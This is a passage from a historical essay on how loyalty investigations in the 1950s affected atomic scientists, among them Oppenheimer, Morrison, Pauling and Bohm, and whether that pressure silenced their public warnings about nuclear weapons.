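Strauss's conduct supports them. He told Eisenhower that he could not do his job at the AEC if Oppenheimer had any connection with the program. He chose the members of the Gray Board, and during its deliberations he and Robb asked Hoover to meet the members and encourage an adverse finding, but Hoover declined. Harold Green, the AEC lawyer who drafted Nichols's letter of charges, later wrote that Strauss published the transcript to bring Smyth, Zuckert and Murray into line, because an FBI bug had recorded Oppenheimer's lawyers saying it would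 damage him. According to Green, the commissioners first discussed publication on June 7, four days before Zuckert lost his papers on the train.

Others argue that Oppenheimer could not expect a clearance in 1954, whatever he thought about the hydrogen bomb, because he had lied to security officers. Wellerstein (2022), in *Oppenheimer*, accepts much of both arguments. He calls the motive for the case a sham and the hearing unfair, but finds it very hard to say that Oppenheimer met the standards of the time. He thinks the AEC would probably have revoked the clearance even if it had followed its own procedures.

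The other advisers who opposed a crash program in 1949 kept their access. Rabi, who had joined Fermi in calling the hydrogen bomb evil, later succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the advisory committee. Opposing the bomb was therefore not enough to cost a scientist his clearance. The Chevalier story was not enough either, since officials who knew of it had repeatedly left Oppenheimer in place between 1943 and 1953.

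The comparisons are imperfect because Eisenhower had tightened the standard by the end of 1953, and some of Oppenheimer's other contradictions came out only at the hearing. Still, the most likely explanation is that both causes were necessary. His opinions had made enemies who wanted him out of government, and his lies gave them a case they could win.

The commissioners' votes fit this explanation. Truman had appointed Smyth, Zuckert and Murray, and if all three had supported Oppenheimer he would have won. Zuckert and Murray both said that his hydrogen bomb advice played no part in their decisions, and Murray argued the point at such length that he seems to have meant it. But they were judging a record that Strauss and Robb had done much to shape. A fairer hearing might have left them with fewer contradictions to consider, though the Chevalier story would still have been among them.

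### The missing testimony and the 2022 order

Polenberg says officials removed all discussion of classified matters from the transcript that the AEC published in 1954 and marked the cuts with asterisks, which stood for anything from a word to several pages. As long as the gaps remained, readers could suspect that the missing passages contained the real evidence against Oppenheimer.

The Department of Energy, the AEC's successor, released the missing passages in 2014. The censors had been removing atomic and military secrets, so the new text was more likely to concern weapons than Oppenheimer's friends. Smyth had read the complete record in 1954 and written that the investigative files held no further substantial evidence for the majority's conclusions, which other people could now check.

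Politicians had already begun to honor Oppenheimer without addressing the ruling. In April 2004 the Senate's energy committee unanimously passed a resolution that recognized his loyal service and his contributions to physics and defense but did not mention the 1954 hearing.

On December 16, 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the AEC's decision. Granholm (2022), in *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision*, said that the AEC had used a flawed process that broke its own regulations. In the order, she wrote that these failures were "material to the fairness of the proceeding".

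Even Campbell, a commissioner who voted against Oppenheimer, complained in 1954 that the AEC was departing from its procedures. In May, while the board was still deliberating, the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to bring the case before themselves at every step. Campbell objected to changing the rules in the middle of a case. He also thought the commissioners should not have let Garrison submit a written brief to them. Allowing the brief helped Oppenheimer, so breaking a rule was not always unfair to him, and the secret surveillance of his lawyers was far more serious than either departure Campbell objected to.

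The order did not address whether Oppenheimer deserved a clearance. Wellerstein thinks the department had good reason to avoid the question. If Granholm had rejected the findings on character, she would have seemed to say that people with clearances may lie to security officers. If she had rejected the findings on associations, she would have had trouble refusing a clearance today to someone with many friends in a radical group. Relying on procedure let her correct an injustice without restricting her department's future clearance decisions.

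Will Thomas, replying to Wellerstein's article, thought this made the department sound too cautious. He pointed out that the order also described the removal of Oppenheimer's clearance as politically motivated. Almost half the Senate and every living former director of Los Alamos had asked for a review, so Granholm had strong political support. The American Spectator opposed the order in *The Undeserved Rehabilitation of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, which argues that the AEC had rightly revoked the clearance. A reader can accept both that argument and Granholm's finding, because an unfair hearing may reach a correct result.

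### Spying and Party membership

Borden had accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet agent, but the Gray Board found nothing to support the accusation. When Borden testified, Gray said the board had "no evidence before it" that Oppenheimer had acted as a spy, according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. Even Murray, who called Oppenheimer disloyal, did not accuse him of passing secrets.

Soviet records have since supported Oppenheimer on this point. In the 1990s Alexander Vassiliev, a Russian journalist and former KGB officer, took extensive notes on KGB files in Moscow. He and the American historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr used those notes to write *Spies* (2009), which concluded that Oppenheimer was not a Soviet agent. Late in the war, Soviet intelligence officers were still looking for a way to approach him, which they would not have needed to do if he had already been working for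 them. Some earlier writers had accused Oppenheimer on the word of Pavel Sudoplatov, a former Soviet intelligence officer, but the KGB material did not support Sudoplatov's claim.

Historians still disagree about whether Oppenheimer had been a member of the Communist Party. Haynes and Klehr believe he was a secret member until about 1942. Part of the evidence comes from people who knew him at Berkeley. Chevalier later wrote that he and Oppenheimer had belonged to the same closed unit of the Party, and Gordon Griffiths, another Berkeley Communist, described a similar group of professors. Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin, Oppenheimer's biographers, think the unit was closer to an informal discussion group and that nobody has shown he ever submitted to Party discipline.

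The officials of 1954 had less evidence. The Gray Board called Oppenheimer an active fellow traveler but found no evidence that he was a Communist Party member in the strict sense. Smyth noted that the Communists who claimed him as a comrade did not know him, while Steve Nelson, a Party organizer who did, had said Oppenheimer was not a Marxist. Wellerstein, taking a middle position, thinks Oppenheimer was probably closer to the Party than he ever admitted but doubts that he was a card-carrying member.

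Some of this dispute is about what counts as membership. Oppenheimer gave money through the Party and met its officials, and a secret unit of professors might have kept no cards or dues records. If he did consider himself a member, his denials in 1954 were false, and the AEC's finding about his truthfulness had a stronger basis than the commissioners could have known. Membership still wouldn't prove that he had given away secrets. It was legal, and most American Communists never spied for anyone.

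## Philip Morrison and Linus Pauling

The AEC ended Oppenheimer's work as a government adviser by withdrawing his clearance. Philip Morrison and Linus Pauling depended much less on clearances, because both taught at universities, did research that needed no secret information, and addressed their warnings mainly to the public. Their opponents pressured them through trustees, passports, research grants and congressional subpoenas.

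### Morrison's bomb work and his peace campaign

Morrison took his doctorate under Oppenheimer at Berkeley in 1940. According to French's biographical article *Morrison, Philip*, he had joined the Young Communist League in 1938 and the Communist Party in 1939. He joined the Manhattan Project in Chicago in late 1942. He and a colleague suggested that the Allies could find German reactors by checking whether the rivers that cooled them had warmed slightly, and Groves made him an informal adviser on intelligence. At Los Alamos he helped design the plutonium core of the bomb, and on the Pacific island of Tinian he helped assemble the one that destroyed Nagasaki. He walked through the ruins of Hiroshima a month after the bombing.

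That December Morrison described the destruction to Senator McMahon's committee, and one member called him the most eloquent witness he had heard in Congress. Morrison also drafted the aims of the Federation of American Scientists. He began teaching at Cornell University in 1946, and while there he attacked loyalty investigations and called on the United States to promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first. His Cornell colleague Hans Bethe shared some of these opinions, but Morrison also spoke for the American Peace Crusade, which congressional investigators considered a Communist front.

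The investigators had some grounds for concern. Moscow was promoting an international peace campaign, led by the French Communist physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, to outlaw atomic weapons when the United States had far more of them than the Soviet Union. Morrison had helped build the bomb and had seen Hiroshima, so he could persuade people whom Party officials could not. Still, his accusers cited his speeches and associates, and did not identify any secret he had given away.

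### Morrison's promises to Cornell

In April 1951 a HUAC report named Morrison as part of the Communist "peace offensive". Theodore Wright, Cornell's acting president, soon received about 25 letters and calls from trustees. *The Morrison Case*, by Altschuler and Kramnick, uses the university's presidential papers to reconstruct what Wright asked of Morrison and how Morrison answered.

| Wright's request | Morrison's answer |
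|---|---|
| Stop sponsoring student groups that were not scientific | Agreed |
| Separate his political opinions from Cornell's when speaking in public | Agreed, for non-scientific talks off campus |
| Stop appearing sympathetically alongside "avowed and proven communists" | Refused to leave the American Peace Crusade |

Morrison told Wright that after Hiroshima he was convinced some people had to speak for peace in America's own interest. Wright's academic cabinet then discussed at length whether to dismiss Morrison. Wright opposed dismissal because the faculty would see it as a violation of academic freedom, but mainly because he believed Morrison was "an almost rabid pacifist" and not a Communist. Wright's predecessor had promised the trustees to dismiss any teacher proven to be an active Communist, so Morrison might have lost his job if Wright had judged his politics differently.

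### The 1953 hearing and the delayed promotion

Early in 1953 J. B. Matthews, a researcher for several congressional committees, told the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee that Morrison had one of the most incriminating pro-Communist records in the academic world. Cornell's new president, Deane Malott, appointed five professors to investigate. They went to New York to question Matthews but met only his associate, who showed them about fifty index cards and would not explain them. The cards seemed to list where Morrison had spoken, to whom and when. The professors saved Morrison's job partly by treating his warnings as a symptom of guilt. They found no grounds for charges, but reported that guilt over the bomb had left "a blind or weakened spot" in his political thinking.

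The subcommittee questioned Morrison in Boston that May, while he was on leave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its chairman, William Jenner, had promised that only witnesses who refused to talk in private would have to appear in public. The Harvard Crimson's *Jenner Brings Obliging Witness Before Public* reported that he put Morrison in front of television cameras anyway, though he conceded that Morrison had already given full information in the closed session. Morrison admitted that he had once been a Communist, but nobody asked whether he still was. He told reporters he had been ready to say no and thought the omission was deliberate.

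The Associated Press reported that he answered every question, but French says he declined to name anyone else. Both accounts could be true if the senators did not press him for names.

The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's *Subversive Influence in the Educational Process* shows that the senators were also interested in what Morrison had written about atomic weapons. The subcommittee's lawyer, Robert Morris, asked about Morrison's review of a book by the British physicist P. M. S. Blackett, who argued that even a thousand atomic bombs would not decide a major war by themselves. Morrison had agreed with him in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1949. He replied that he had written "an honest review", and Jenner put it in the record. The review showed Morrison's views on strategy but was weak evidence about his loyalty.

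The subcommittee released Morrison the next day without criticism. But Malott told him that, given his past, his present activities had to be "especially discreet". Morrison asked for a list of organizations to avoid. Malott refused, saying it was not an administrator's place to keep "taboo lists", though he hoped Morrison would leave every organization outside his professional field. This left Morrison free in principle, but he had to guess which appearances the trustees might hold against him.

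The physics department voted in 1954 to make Morrison a full professor. Malott held back the recommendation for a year, and then several trustees demanded an investigation. Their committee met seven times and questioned Morrison under oath for two days. The department's full professors threatened to recommend no more promotions until Morrison got his. The board approved his promotion in January 1957, adding that it "regrets and deplores" some of his activities.

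Altschuler and Kramnick do not report that Morrison broke either of his two promises of 1951. Malott complained in 1953 about his very visible work for the American Peace Crusade, but Morrison had never agreed to give that up. French says Morrison complied when two presidents asked him to tone down his activism. French also says his activism revived in the 1970s, after he moved to MIT, which suggests that he had been quieter for some years. Delaying his promotion may have done more to restrain his activism than Cornell's requests did.

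Morrison also recalled, in Gingerich and Kaiser (2003), *Interview of Philip Morrison*, that his peace advocacy had made it hard to get a passport and that he did not visit Europe until some time in the 1960s.

### Pauling's passport and grants

Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), had worked on explosives for the government during the war. By 1950 he was a prominent critic of American nuclear policy and had publicly defended the legal rights of Communists. His research on proteins didn't require secret information, but he needed to meet foreign colleagues and relied partly on federal money.

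In January 1952 Pauling applied for a passport to attend a Royal Society meeting in England on May 1. The meeting was to discuss the structure of proteins, including whether his alpha helix, a spiral arrangement of the protein chain, could explain the structure of hair and similar materials. In February he received a refusal from Ruth Shipley of the State Department's Passport Division, who wrote that his trip "would not be in the best interests of the United States", according to Oregon State University's *Proteins, Passports, and the Prize (1950-1954)*.

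In an Academy of Achievement interview, Pauling said he had been scheduled to speak first at the meeting but had to miss it. He said officials gave him only vague reasons, including that his anti-Communist statements had not been strong enough. At the time, Soviet chemists were attacking his theory of chemical bonding as ideologically unsound. That June he wrote but did not publish a 17-page manuscript, *The Department of State and the Structure of Proteins* (1952), about how the refusal had affected his research.

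Today in Civil Liberties History credits publicity with getting Pauling and his wife limited passports in time for the meeting. Pauling's own account is more believable on that point, though he did get a limited passport later in 1952. The department gave him a full one in 1954, when he had to travel to Stockholm to receive the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

The Public Health Service also stopped grants to Pauling and some other scientists in this period because of reports about their loyalty, though their research was not secret. During the 1949 fellowship dispute, scientists had feared that Congress would require such cutoffs, but the agency acted on its own. The Academy of Achievement says Pauling lost friends, research funding, and eventually his job at Caltech because of his campaigning.

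### *Kent v. Dulles*

Shipley could refuse Pauling in one sentence because the law let the Secretary of State issue passports but did not clearly specify when he had to. The Supreme Court limited this power in June 1958, in a case brought by the artist Rockwell Kent. The State Department had accused Kent of following the Communist line, refused him a passport, and would not consider his application further until he stated under oath whether he had ever been a Communist. Kent argued that his politics had nothing to do with his right to travel.

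The Supreme Court ruled for Kent, 5 to 4, in *Kent v. Dulles*. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that the freedom to travel is part of the liberty that the Fifth Amendment protects, so the government cannot take it away without due process of law. Officials had traditionally refused passports to people who were not citizens or who were trying to escape the law. Douglas read the passport statutes narrowly and found no sign that Congress had let the Secretary of State add beliefs and associations to those grounds.

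The decision left open whether Congress could explicitly grant the power, as did the clearance ruling in *Greene* a year later. President Eisenhower asked for a new law within weeks, but Congress did not pass one. The department could no longer demand political affidavits or turn someone down as Shipley had turned down Pauling when he wanted to attend the protein meeting six years earlier. It could still use a 1950 statute against members of registered Communist organizations until the Court struck down that provision in 1964.

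### The petition and the demand for names

In May 1957 Pauling gave a speech in St. Louis against nuclear testing. He later told the Academy of Achievement that the response to it led him to draft a petition with the biologist Barry Commoner and Edward Condon, whose long clearance fight had ended three years earlier. They sent it to 25 scientists, who all signed. Pauling, his wife, some students and people from his laboratory then mailed hundreds of copies, and within a month or two about 2,000 American scientists had signed.

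Pauling took the appeal abroad and submitted it to the United Nations on January 13, 1958. The title in Oregon State University's archive names Pauling "and 9234 Other Scientists", which makes 9,235 signers. They included 37 Nobel laureates, 2,875 Americans and 3,769 people from socialist countries. Some accounts of Pauling's life give the number as 11,021, probably because more people signed after he submitted the list.

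Two years later the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee subpoenaed Pauling to testify about Communist support for the campaign against testing. He had already sworn that he was not a Communist. On June 21, 1960, he refused to identify the people who had helped him gather signatures. He said in The Press' *Anti-Test Campaign* (1960) that his conscience would not let him protect himself "by sacrificing the idealistic young people." He expected the subcommittee to use the names for reprisals, whatever it promised.

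Because Pauling did not claim a constitutional right to stay silent, he risked up to a year in jail for contempt of Congress. In 1959 the Supreme Court had upheld the contempt conviction of a college teacher who would not answer HUAC. Outside the hearing room, Pauling called the acting chairman, Senator Thomas Dodd of Connecticut, a "militarist". Dodd answered, as quoted in Time's *He Believes*, "He believes he is working for peace. I know I am working for peace."

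The subcommittee ordered Pauling to return with the material. He asked the federal courts to block the order, but they declined to interfere with a congressional inquiry. The Harvard Crimson's *Men of Good Will* (1960) called the affair persecution and said investigating committees could easily turn into vigilante squads.

Dodd (1960) explained the demand in a published letter, *The Case of Dr. Pauling*. He said the subcommittee wanted to know whether Communists had taken a substantial part in organizing the petition. He said it was not investigating anyone's opinion of testing, and he accepted that most signers had acted in good faith. The subcommittee had asked for the original signatures, because Pauling had given the United Nations typed lists, and for the letters that had come with the signatures. Dodd argued that a petition is a public act, so its organizers had no right to anonymity.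 He called the fear of reprisals "preposterous" because many Americans shared Pauling's opinion and the administration partly shared it.

Dodd had a fair point about openness, since an organized campaign can hide who is running it. But the subcommittee could have checked the signatures by writing to some of the American signers, whose names it already had. The letters it wanted from Pauling would mainly have added the names of the people who had collected the signatures, some of them students or junior laboratory staff. Dodd also considered only what his subcommittee might do, but Condon had lost his offer from New York University without any senator ordering it.

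Pauling appeared again on October 11 and again withheld the names. The subcommittee did not seek a contempt citation. A clipping in his papers is headlined *Witch-hunters Retreat Before Pauling Stand* (1960). The senators may not have wanted to jail a Nobel laureate over a petition, particularly while American diplomats were negotiating a test ban in Geneva. But they published a report the following March. According to The Press' *Pro-Soviet Bias* (1961), it concluded that Pauling had shown "consistent pro-Soviet bias" and that Communists had exploited his petition.

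### Did Pauling exaggerate the danger from fallout?

Pauling recalled saying in his 1957 speech that testing was damaging hundreds of thousands of unborn children and living people. The petition gave no number, but it stated flatly that more tests would lead to "an increase in the number of seriously defective children". Time objected in 1960 that the genetic effect of fallout was still a wide-open scientific question. Edward Teller argued that the extra radiation was trivial compared with natural radiation and the risks of everyday life.

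Both sides could agree on the dose from fallout and still disagree about the harm. Suppose fallout gave each person one chance in 10,000 of a serious injury. Any individual could reasonably ignore the risk, and no doctor could identify the victims, but among the three billion people then alive it would injure 300,000. That calculation works only if harm stays proportional to dose at very low levels. If the body fully repairs small amounts of damage, the number injured could be zero.

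Most of the evidence in 1957 supported Pauling's assumption as it applied to genetic harm. Mutations rose with the dose in animal experiments, and a National Academy of Sciences committee had concluded in 1956 that any added radiation reaching the reproductive organs would cause some mutations. The same committee found that Americans were getting much more radiation from medical X-rays than from fallout. Pauling therefore had good reason to predict some harm, but he should have said how uncertain its size was.

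Later research has supported Pauling more on cancer than on inherited defects. Studies of children born to survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have found no clear rise in inherited disease, but survivors who received higher doses of radiation developed more cancers. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute concluded that radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests had probably caused thousands of thyroid cancers, mostly among people who drank contaminated milk as children. The average yearly dose from fallout worldwide peaked in 1963 at about a twentieth of the natural dose, which is too small for anyone to measure its effect directly. If harm is proportional to dose, as radiation regulators generally still assume, a worldwide total of hundreds of thousands of cancers is plausible.

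The charge that Pauling served Soviet aims has some support too. Two-fifths of the signers lived in socialist countries, where few scientists could have signed such an appeal against their government's wishes. The petition also asked for an immediate agreement without requiring inspections. Critics could feel justified in 1961, when the Soviet Union ended a three-year pause in testing with a series of large explosions it had prepared in secret.

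But inspection mattered much less for the tests that spread fallout around the world, because the United States could detect them from outside Soviet territory, as it had in 1949. Underground tests were the ones that were hard to detect. Soviet support for a ban also doesn't show that the ban would hurt the United States, since children in both countries were drinking milk contaminated by fallout. And when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, Pauling wrote to its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to protest.

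## Who was punished, and whether the warnings stopped

Pauling and Morrison kept teaching through the 1950s, even though both had campaigned loudly and Morrison had been a Communist. Some physicists who said far less in public fared much worse. Robert Oppenheimer's younger brother, Frank, and two of Robert's former students, David Bohm and Bernard Peters, testified to HUAC in 1949. By the end of 1951, none of the three had a post at an American university.

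### Three cases from Oppenheimer's circle

Frank Oppenheimer worked on separating uranium during the war and afterwards spoke in favor of international control. He and his wife had joined the Communist Party in 1937 and left it a few years later. When a Washington newspaper reported this in 1947, he denied having been a member, and repeated the denial to the University of Minnesota, where he taught. In June 1949 he admitted to HUAC that he had been a member but refused to name others. The university accepted his resignation at once. He could not get another university post for about ten years, and he spent most of that time raising cattle in Colorado.

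Bohm, who had briefly belonged to the Communist Party during the war, refused to answer HUAC's questions about it. Princeton suspended him after his indictment for contempt of Congress, then let his contract run out within weeks of his acquittal. He found work in Brazil, where American officials took away his passport.

Peters had been an anti-Nazi activist in Germany, where the Nazis held him in the Dachau concentration camp for a few months. He escaped to the United States soon afterwards. He was teaching at the University of Rochester when Robert Oppenheimer told HUAC, in a closed session, that Peters had been a Communist Party member in Germany. Peters denied to the committee that he had ever belonged to the Party, but a Rochester newspaper soon printed parts of Oppenheimer's testimony.

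According to the American Institute of Physics, Condon reacted by asking Oppenheimer whether he was "so foolish as to think you can buy immunity for yourself by turning informer," while Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf wrote more gently. Rochester's conservative president, Alan Valentine, demanded proof and, as a colleague of Peters remembered it, threatened to sue. Oppenheimer then published a letter vouching for Peters's loyalty. He still said that Peters had taken part in the Communist movement in Germany, and did not mention that Peters's politics there had centered on resisting the Nazis.

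Rochester kept Peters and soon promoted him. But he had trouble getting the State Department's permission for the travel his cosmic ray research required, and in 1951 he moved to an institute in India. He never lost a job over the accusation, so his departure was more voluntary than Bohm's.

### Ten scientists compared

| Scientist | Public warnings | Communist ties | Need for a clearance or public post | Penalty |
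|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard | Many, from 1945 | None known | High until 1946 | Army surveillance; lost his contract and a laboratory job |
| Edward Condon | Many | None shown | High | Years of reviews; suspended clearance; lost job offers |
| Robert Oppenheimer | Some; most of his advice was secret | Close until about 1942; membership disputed | High as an adviser | Lost his clearance |
| Philip Morrison | Many | Party member from 1939 | Low | Hearings; promotion delayed for years |
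| Linus Pauling | Many | None shown | Low, but needed a passport and grants | Lost a passport and grants; subpoenas |
| Hans Bethe | Several, against the hydrogen bomb | None known | High | FBI inquiries and censorship; kept his clearance |
| I. I. Rabi | Few | None known | High as an adviser | None known |
| Frank Oppenheimer | Some | Party member from 1937 | Low | About ten years without a university post |
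| David Bohm | Few or none | Party member briefly | Low | Contempt trial; lost his post and passport |
| Bernard Peters | Few or none | Accused; denied membership | Low, but needed to travel | Trouble traveling; left the country |

Bethe and Rabi both warned about the hydrogen bomb and were not punished, which suggests that warnings alone did not bring punishment. Rabi's case is weak evidence, because the government kept his harshest words about the bomb secret until 1974. Bethe's is stronger, because he criticized the bomb in public and still kept his clearance. But officials also needed him. Schneir and Schneir point out that the hydrogen bomb program could not succeed without the cooperation of key physicists, and Bethe did go back to work on it.

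Less valuable people could be punished for milder opinions. John Mauchly, who had helped design ENIAC, an early electronic computer, lost his clearance in January 1950. According to Drueding, this was because someone claimed to have seen his name on a petition for civilian control of atomic energy. Congress had made civilian control law more than three years earlier. If his file contained nothing worse, he lost his clearance for supporting that policy.

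The other explanation is that officials were really punishing Communist ties. New Politics' *McCarthyism Then and Now* argues that the main victims of the Red Scare were people with current or, more often, past connections to the Party, and that "innocent liberals" were not the target. Frank Oppenheimer and Bohm fit this description, but Condon and Pauling do not. Communist ties also do not explain why officials added Robert Oppenheimer's hydrogen bomb advice to the charges about his associations.

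Both causes contributed in Oppenheimer's case, and the same combination could explain Morrison's troubles at Cornell. It does not explain Bohm's, because he had said little about weapons. HUAC wanted him mainly as a witness in its search for wartime spies at Berkeley.

Employers then decided whether the accused kept their jobs. Morrison and Frank Oppenheimer both admitted to Congress that they had belonged to the Communist Party. Cornell kept Morrison, but Minnesota let Oppenheimer go. Oppenheimer had earlier denied his membership, which gave Minnesota a reason that Cornell may not have had. Princeton dropped Bohm even though a court had acquitted him. The first employer's decision mattered a great deal because few others would risk hiring someone who had been dismissed. The historian Ellen Schrecker writes in *Protecting the Myth of the Ivory Tower* that only a few professors who lost their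 jobs to McCarthyism could find new ones. The rest had no academic work for nearly ten years, and either left the country or gave up their careers as scholars.

Bethe's case shows that public warnings did not always end a scientist's access, and Condon's shows that a scientist could lose it without anyone showing he was a Communist. But the ten cases cannot show how much each factor raised the risk, because the table has nearly as many possible causes as people, and several of those causes occur together. For example, all three admitted Party members were Oppenheimer's relatives or former students, so the table cannot separate the effect of membership from the effect of knowing him.

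The ten are also famous, often because of what happened to them. A chemist who wanted to sign a petition but didn't because he feared for his clearance would not appear in any such table. Historians could estimate the risk properly by tracing everyone who signed the 1945 petitions and comparing their careers with those of similar colleagues who did not sign.

### What researchers have measured

In *“Atomic Secrets,” Physicists, and the Cold War*, the historian David Kaiser (2007) counted the witnesses, hearings and hearing days that HUAC devoted to different academic fields between 1946 and 1955. Theoretical physicists were the most frequent targets. He found more than a dozen cases from 1948 to 1954, all connected to Robert Oppenheimer. Theoretical physics was a small profession, so adjusting these counts for its size would probably make the difference larger.

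Kaiser thinks the connection to Oppenheimer may explain which people HUAC chose, but not what it accused them of. To explain the accusations, he looks at how Americans imagined the atomic secret. More than 125,000 people worked on the bomb, including metallurgists, chemists and engineers. But the Army's official account, published in August 1945, had to leave out anything useful for making bombs, so it was mostly about theory and gave readers the impression that theorists had built the weapon. Until 1948, most public discussion still treated the secret as industrial know-how. In September of that year, HUAC claimed that a "Scientist X" had given a Communist agent a "complicated formula", and after that newspapers increasingly described the secret as something a person could write down.

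This made theorists look dangerous whatever they thought about arms control. In 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wrote that they had "an almost diseased yearning to remold the world" in the image of their own science. Officials had real spies in mind, such as Klaus Fuchs, who was a theorist. But the stereotype could hurt Bohm as easily as Morrison, even though only Morrison had campaigned.

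The best statistical evidence on how accusations affected careers comes from Hollywood. Tan and Wang (2024), in *McCarthyism, Media, and Political Repression*, matched actors accused of Communist ties with former costars who had similar traits. The two groups' careers had followed similar paths before the accusations. Afterwards, the accused appeared in about one fewer film or television title per year, a drop roughly equal to the average actor's yearly output. The effect lasted through much of the 1950s, and longer for those who had refused to cooperate with HUAC.

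Tan and Wang also found that among actors, writers and directors alike, people who had publicly opposed HUAC were more likely to be accused later, so speaking out carried its own risk. They found that films with accused actors earned no less at the box office, which suggests that studios dropped people because they mistakenly feared a public backlash. Trustees and university presidents may have misjudged donors and legislators in the same way. But actors depend on being hired again and again, while tenured professors have more protection, so the size of the effect may have been different for physicists. Tan and Wang know of only one comparable study of scientists, a 2022 paper by Moser and Parsa on scientists' research output.

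Neither kind of count includes people who kept their jobs by keeping quiet. Two social psychologists, Jahoda and Cook, looked for such people in Washington in the autumn of 1951. Their study, *Security Measures and Freedom of Thought* (1952), draws on long interviews with 15 university teachers and 70 professional-level federal employees from more than a dozen agencies. The interviewers first asked each person how they would advise a loyal colleague who had just learned that his neighbor had been accused of being a Communist.

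Many of the employees had rules for staying out of trouble. They advised against signing a petition without being sure who was behind it, and several recommended avoiding all controversial subjects, including atomic energy. One man had burned his old copies of *New Masses*, and another took an earlier bus to work because he had overheard regular riders on his usual one discussing politics. Most of the people interviewed nonetheless thought some security program was necessary.

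They were reacting to more than the chance of dismissal. According to an official statement that Jahoda and Cook cite, boards cleared about 60 of the employees they fully investigated for every one they did not. But employees who were cleared could still spend months in fear and hundreds of dollars on lawyers, and they might face the same charges again when they changed jobs. One senior official said managers in his department would not hire anyone if there was "the vaguest doubt that he is anything but a conservative". The managers did not have to give a reason, so rejected applicants never learned why, and there was no record of a loyalty case.

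Jahoda and Cook chose people who were willing to talk for hours and did not try to make the group representative. Their interviews show that people censored themselves, including on atomic energy, but not how common this was. A later article, *Morale in the Federal Civil Service*, still offered "suggestions" instead of exact figures, and explained that apparently nobody else had been in a position to study the psychological effects since.

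For *The Academic Mind* (1958), Paul Lazarsfeld and Wagner Thielens surveyed a much larger sample, 2,451 social scientists at American colleges in 1955. They found widespread apprehension, especially among teachers with liberal opinions. But unlike weapons physicists, economists and historians did not need security clearances, and worried teachers might still have said what they thought.

Changes in what scholars wrote can also be mistaken for effects of political pressure. Historians often say that American economists took up mathematics in the 1940s and 1950s partly because equations were politically safe. *McCarthyism and the Mathematization of Economics* (Weintraub, 2016) found no good evidence for this claim and some evidence against it. Physicists who stopped writing about arms control may have been frightened, but they may also have been busy or discouraged.

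### Why the Federation declined

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is the best place to look for that difference, because it was the atomic scientists' main public voice. It had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to its *Our History*. In its *FAS in the 1960s*, a lawyer who later worked there remembers about 2,000 members around 1958, though he warns that fifty-year-old memories are unreliable. If both figures are roughly right, membership fell by about a fifth during the worst decade of loyalty pressure.

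According to an encyclopedia entry, *Federation of American Scientists*, the organization had about 30 chapters in the 1950s but only two by 1970. In 1969 its annual budget was roughly $7,000. By then the Supreme Court had limited the loyalty and passport programs, and McCarthy had been dead for twelve years, so loyalty pressure is a poor explanation for the Federation's lowest point. Membership grew by 450 percent between 1970 and 1974 under a new president, Jeremy Stone.

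The Federation helped to win a major law in 1946, within a year of its founding, but it did much less afterward, a decline that membership figures don't show. Fear of Communists was part of the reason. In July 1946 the Federation's chairman, William Higinbotham, was worried about FBI surveillance. An informer reported that someone from the movement had told the Attorney General that Communists were trying to take it over. The Attorney General offered to have suspects checked. Two days later, Drueding writes, Daniel Melcher lost his job as head of the movement's educational arm. Thirteen of the arm's 14 staff then resigned.

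The Federation was also running out of money. By September 1946 it owed $10,000, having spent only about $23,000 in the first eight months of the year. Einstein's Emergency Committee was raising large sums but could not pay for lobbying without losing its tax exemption.

The failure of international control did at least as much damage. As talks at the United Nations stalled, some scientists began to argue for a world government, others wanted to keep supporting the United Nations, and Harold Urey considered an alliance against totalitarian states. In April 1948 only eight of the Emergency Committee's 12 members signed a statement of its position. Its fundraiser, Harold Oram, reported that at least 15,000 Americans still supported the committee financially, but he could not ask them for more while its members disagreed about what the money was for. The committee stopped raising funds that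 year. Its donors had not been scared away, but the scientists no longer had a plan to offer them, in large part because the Soviet Union had rejected the American one.

Military funding also gave physicists less reason to protest. Physics World notes that most American scientists served the defense effort in these years, some merely by taking research funds and others by improving weapons. Many of the best known became government advisers and could make their arguments in private. Funding and loyalty pressure reinforced each other, because a physicist whose laboratory depended on Navy contracts had more to lose if the Navy doubted his loyalty. But many would have gone back to research anyway, since the Federation's early members were mostly young people who had put off their careers for the war, and lobbying Congress was unpaid.

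Loyalty pressure therefore weakened the Federation early and made some members cautious, but the movement would probably have shrunk anyway. The Soviet refusal put its main goal out of reach, and the movement had already achieved another goal, civilian control.

### Protests, science advisers and the test ban

In June 1954, when fear of losing a clearance should have been near its height, scientists protested against the Gray Board's report on Oppenheimer. At Los Alamos, 282 people signed a petition in one day. The total reached 492, more than half the laboratory's scientific staff, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The petition went to Eisenhower and to the AEC commissioners, who controlled the signers' clearances. Another 214 scientists at Argonne, an AEC laboratory near Chicago, sent the agency their own letter.

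Most of the statements attacked the board's complaint that Oppenheimer lacked enthusiasm. The council of the American Physical Society said that charges based on policy disagreements seemed to be customary in Russia. It warned that advisers might start giving advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid." The University of Illinois chapter of the Federation predicted that any physicist willing to work for the government might soon be accused of having associated with Oppenheimer.

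The signers were protected by their numbers, since the AEC could not dismiss half of Los Alamos and still build weapons. They were also defending a respected colleague, which is easier than telling an employer that its product endangers the world. Still, people frightened into complete silence would not have signed. The protests did not save Oppenheimer's clearance, though they may have helped persuade Nichols and the commissioners to drop the complaint about enthusiasm.

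Eisenhower had worried about such a reaction. *Science in the McCarthy Period*, by the historian Lawrence Badash, quotes him as saying the case had to be handled so that "all our scientists are not made out to be Reds." Badash presents these years as a training ground for scientists as public citizens. The Los Alamos petition lends this view some support, because it gave political practice to hundreds of people who had kept out of politics.

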